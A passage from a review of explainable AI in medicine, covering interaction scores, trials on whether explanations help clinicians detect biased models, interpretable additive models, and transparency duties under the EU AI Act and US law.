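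*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found that radiologists rarely used numerical scores but often looked at the heatmap. Cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mostly saw SHAP scores as a good quick overview, and one suggested showing them by default and further explanations on click.

Interaction scores would fit this layered design. The default screen could show the effects of a few individual variables and add an interacting pair only when leaving it out would mislead the reader, for example when one measurement reverses the effect of another. Nobody has yet shown that clinicians read such a display correctly.

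### How papers word their interaction plots

Li and colleagues write that the interaction patterns in their plots "describe the fitted model and suggest relationships for further investigation." They say that, of inflammation and variation in red-cell size, one may modify the *predictive* contribution of the other in the model, but that the plots do not prove any disease pathway.

Their plots also lack a caution that the results warrant. In the second hospital, the forest had an AUC of 0.887 (95% confidence interval 0.850–0.924) and a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.867, so the forest's interactions improved predictions little, if at all. The forest also fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it may have memorised some of these interactions.

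Xu and colleagues call their interaction analysis exploratory in the methods section, but they conclude in the abstract that the findings "establish a physiologically interpretable template" for injury risk. Thirty-seven injuries are too few to support that conclusion.

Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the high SHAP rank of high blood pressure to its joint effect with high cholesterol and hypertension. Hypertension is another name for high blood pressure, so a joint effect between those two columns probably reflects how the study merged its data sources rather than anything about diabetes.

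*Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of AI for predicting heart damage from cancer drugs, warns that a high SHAP value shows a variable's influence on the model but does not identify a biological mechanism. This is also true of interaction scores, for the causal reasons given earlier. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* adds that in a small cohort from one hospital, the rankings may change with the sample.

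In the drug-dose example, it would be accurate to say that a high dose raises the network's predicted risk more when kidney function is poor. Claiming that poor kidney function makes high doses dangerous would require evidence from studies that changed patients' doses.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch a wrong model

In the best-known trial, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Malcom and Smith describe the design in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Everyone received AI predictions, and about half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced them. Some models were deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density.

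The table shows the change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of about 73% without AI. The figure for biased predictions with a heatmap comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps displayed the fault, but most of the harm remained.

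Later studies give little reason to expect better. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six tested safety, for example by including cases where the AI was wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. In one of the two studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even when its classifications were deliberately made wrong.

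Explanations raise doctors' average accuracy in some trials. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% with predictions alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) also found a gain among 76 dermatologists. But if an AI is usually right, anything that makes doctors follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, whether or not they get better at spotting its errors.

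In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of explaining an AI's advice to 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73.4% of the time, and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. They report a net gain of 3.2 points, but this counts only the benefit from correct advice. Subtracting the harm from wrong advice leaves a gain of 1.9 points (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6). On these figures, explanations raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, even though they make its mistakes more persuasive.

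Results from 2026 point in different directions:

- **Radiologists.** Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 radiologists to different forms of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI and by 7.2 points over a short answer. However, the step-by-step answers were themselves more often correct (80% against 75%). When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and with a short answer (30.6%).
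- **Primary care clinicians and lay people.** Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports on a study of skin disease. Clinicians resisted wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone. Lay people deferred to the AI, most of all when a language model explained its answer.
- **Medical students.** In a trial with 111 students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain.

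Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The more promising designs make doctors compare alternatives. In the two studies with positive safety results, clinicians saw either similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis. The skin-disease researchers suggest asking users for their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Another option is to withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased missed diagnoses. The experiment withheld every wrong prediction, which a real system couldn't do because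 nobody would know in advance which ones were wrong.

None of these trials tested interaction scores. The closest evidence comes from the insulin study, where He and colleagues found that shuffled explanations could make doctors' decisions worse. In Jabbour's trial, a single variable such as age was enough to describe the bias, so interaction scores would have added little. They could help when the fault involves a combination of variables, such as when a network ignores a high dose if the kidney test is missing. A useful trial would introduce such faults and compare how many of them doctors catch with the prediction alone, with single-variable scores and with interaction scores.

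### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heatmap may show that a network relied on part of a lung, but not whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for themselves. The explanation is also an approximation with its own errors. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend validating networks thoroughly on varied groups of patients, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers looking for faults.

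The trials above fit this argument well. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also observes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a randomised trial can show benefit without explaining the model, but the result applies only to the tested combination of model, clinicians and workflow. If specialists corrected the model's errors during the trial, a hospital without those specialists may not see the same benefit.

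An average can also hide a dangerous combination of inputs. A network might fail only when a patient with poor kidney function receives a high dose. If 1% of patients fit that description, a trial of 2,000 would include about 20 of them, and the overall result would barely change even if the network failed on every one.

Interaction measures seem most useful for planning tests of a network. Developers can use them to find combinations of inputs that strongly affect the output, then recruit enough patients with those combinations to test whether the network's predictions are right. Doctors never have to see the scores, and a spurious interaction leads to some extra testing rather than a wrong treatment. The glioma study's figures changed fourfold with the masking scheme, so they would be a poor basis for bedside advice, but they could still help developers choose what to test.

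### Models with the interactions written in

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that an explanation that doesn't match a network perfectly is wrong for some patients, while one that does could replace the network. She also disputes that accuracy requires an opaque model, at least for data whose variables have a clear meaning.

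The sepsis results support this, since logistic regression came close to the forest. But a plain regression can miss real interactions. A compromise is an additive model with a few explicit pairs:

$$\text{log-odds}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where P is a short list of pairs, and the functions f are curves and surfaces learned from data. With 30 variables and ten pairs, the whole model fits into 40 graphs. Nobody has to estimate its interactions by masking, because they are part of the formula.

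Caruana and colleagues (2015) used such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, apparently because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Doctors could see the asthma term and remove it, but they might have missed a similar pattern in a deep network.

One can also build medical knowledge into the model itself, which avoids the problem with constrained explanations in the insulin study. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) did this for prostate cancer, and the constrained model performed about as well as the unconstrained one.

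Additive models do not suit raw images, and they leave out interactions among three or more variables. The division between a variable's own curve and its pair terms is also partly a convention, because adding any function of xᵢ to fᵢ and subtracting it from fᵢⱼ does not change any prediction. Readers can mistake the graphs for descriptions of biology as easily as they can interaction plots. Still, a hospital with tabular data has good reason to try such a model first, and to choose a deep network only if it predicts clearly better on new patients.

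### What the rules require

In the European Union, most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the AI Act of 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a device falls into this category when device law requires an outside body to assess it, which excludes only a narrow group, such as certain low-risk devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, moving the date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

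The amendment did not exempt them. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) had asked for the duties to apply only through existing device law, and objected when legislators refused. That may still change, since a December 2025 European Commission proposal would make device law the main framework and limit the AI Act's role. Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

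Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible for it must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as emergency triage, and not for medical devices in general.

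Research papers often describe these duties too broadly. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* states that any AI system in clinical practice will have to explain its reasoning to users, which goes beyond the Act's text. Kishore and Navaneethan claim that their model meets the Act's requirements because it reports how much weight it gives to each of its three component models. But a doctor can't learn from those weights which of a patient's measurements mattered. One of the weights is also negative, although the published table lists it as a 12.83% share.

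In the United States, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from being classed as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. For products that the Food and Drug Administration does regulate, the agency's guidance calls for the model's logic to be transparent or explainable, according to Malcom and Smith.

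None of these provisions mentions interaction measures, and a manufacturer could meet them without computing any. Single-variable scores arguably don't reveal the basis of a recommendation that depends on a combination of variables, but neither the AI Act nor the US statute settles that question.
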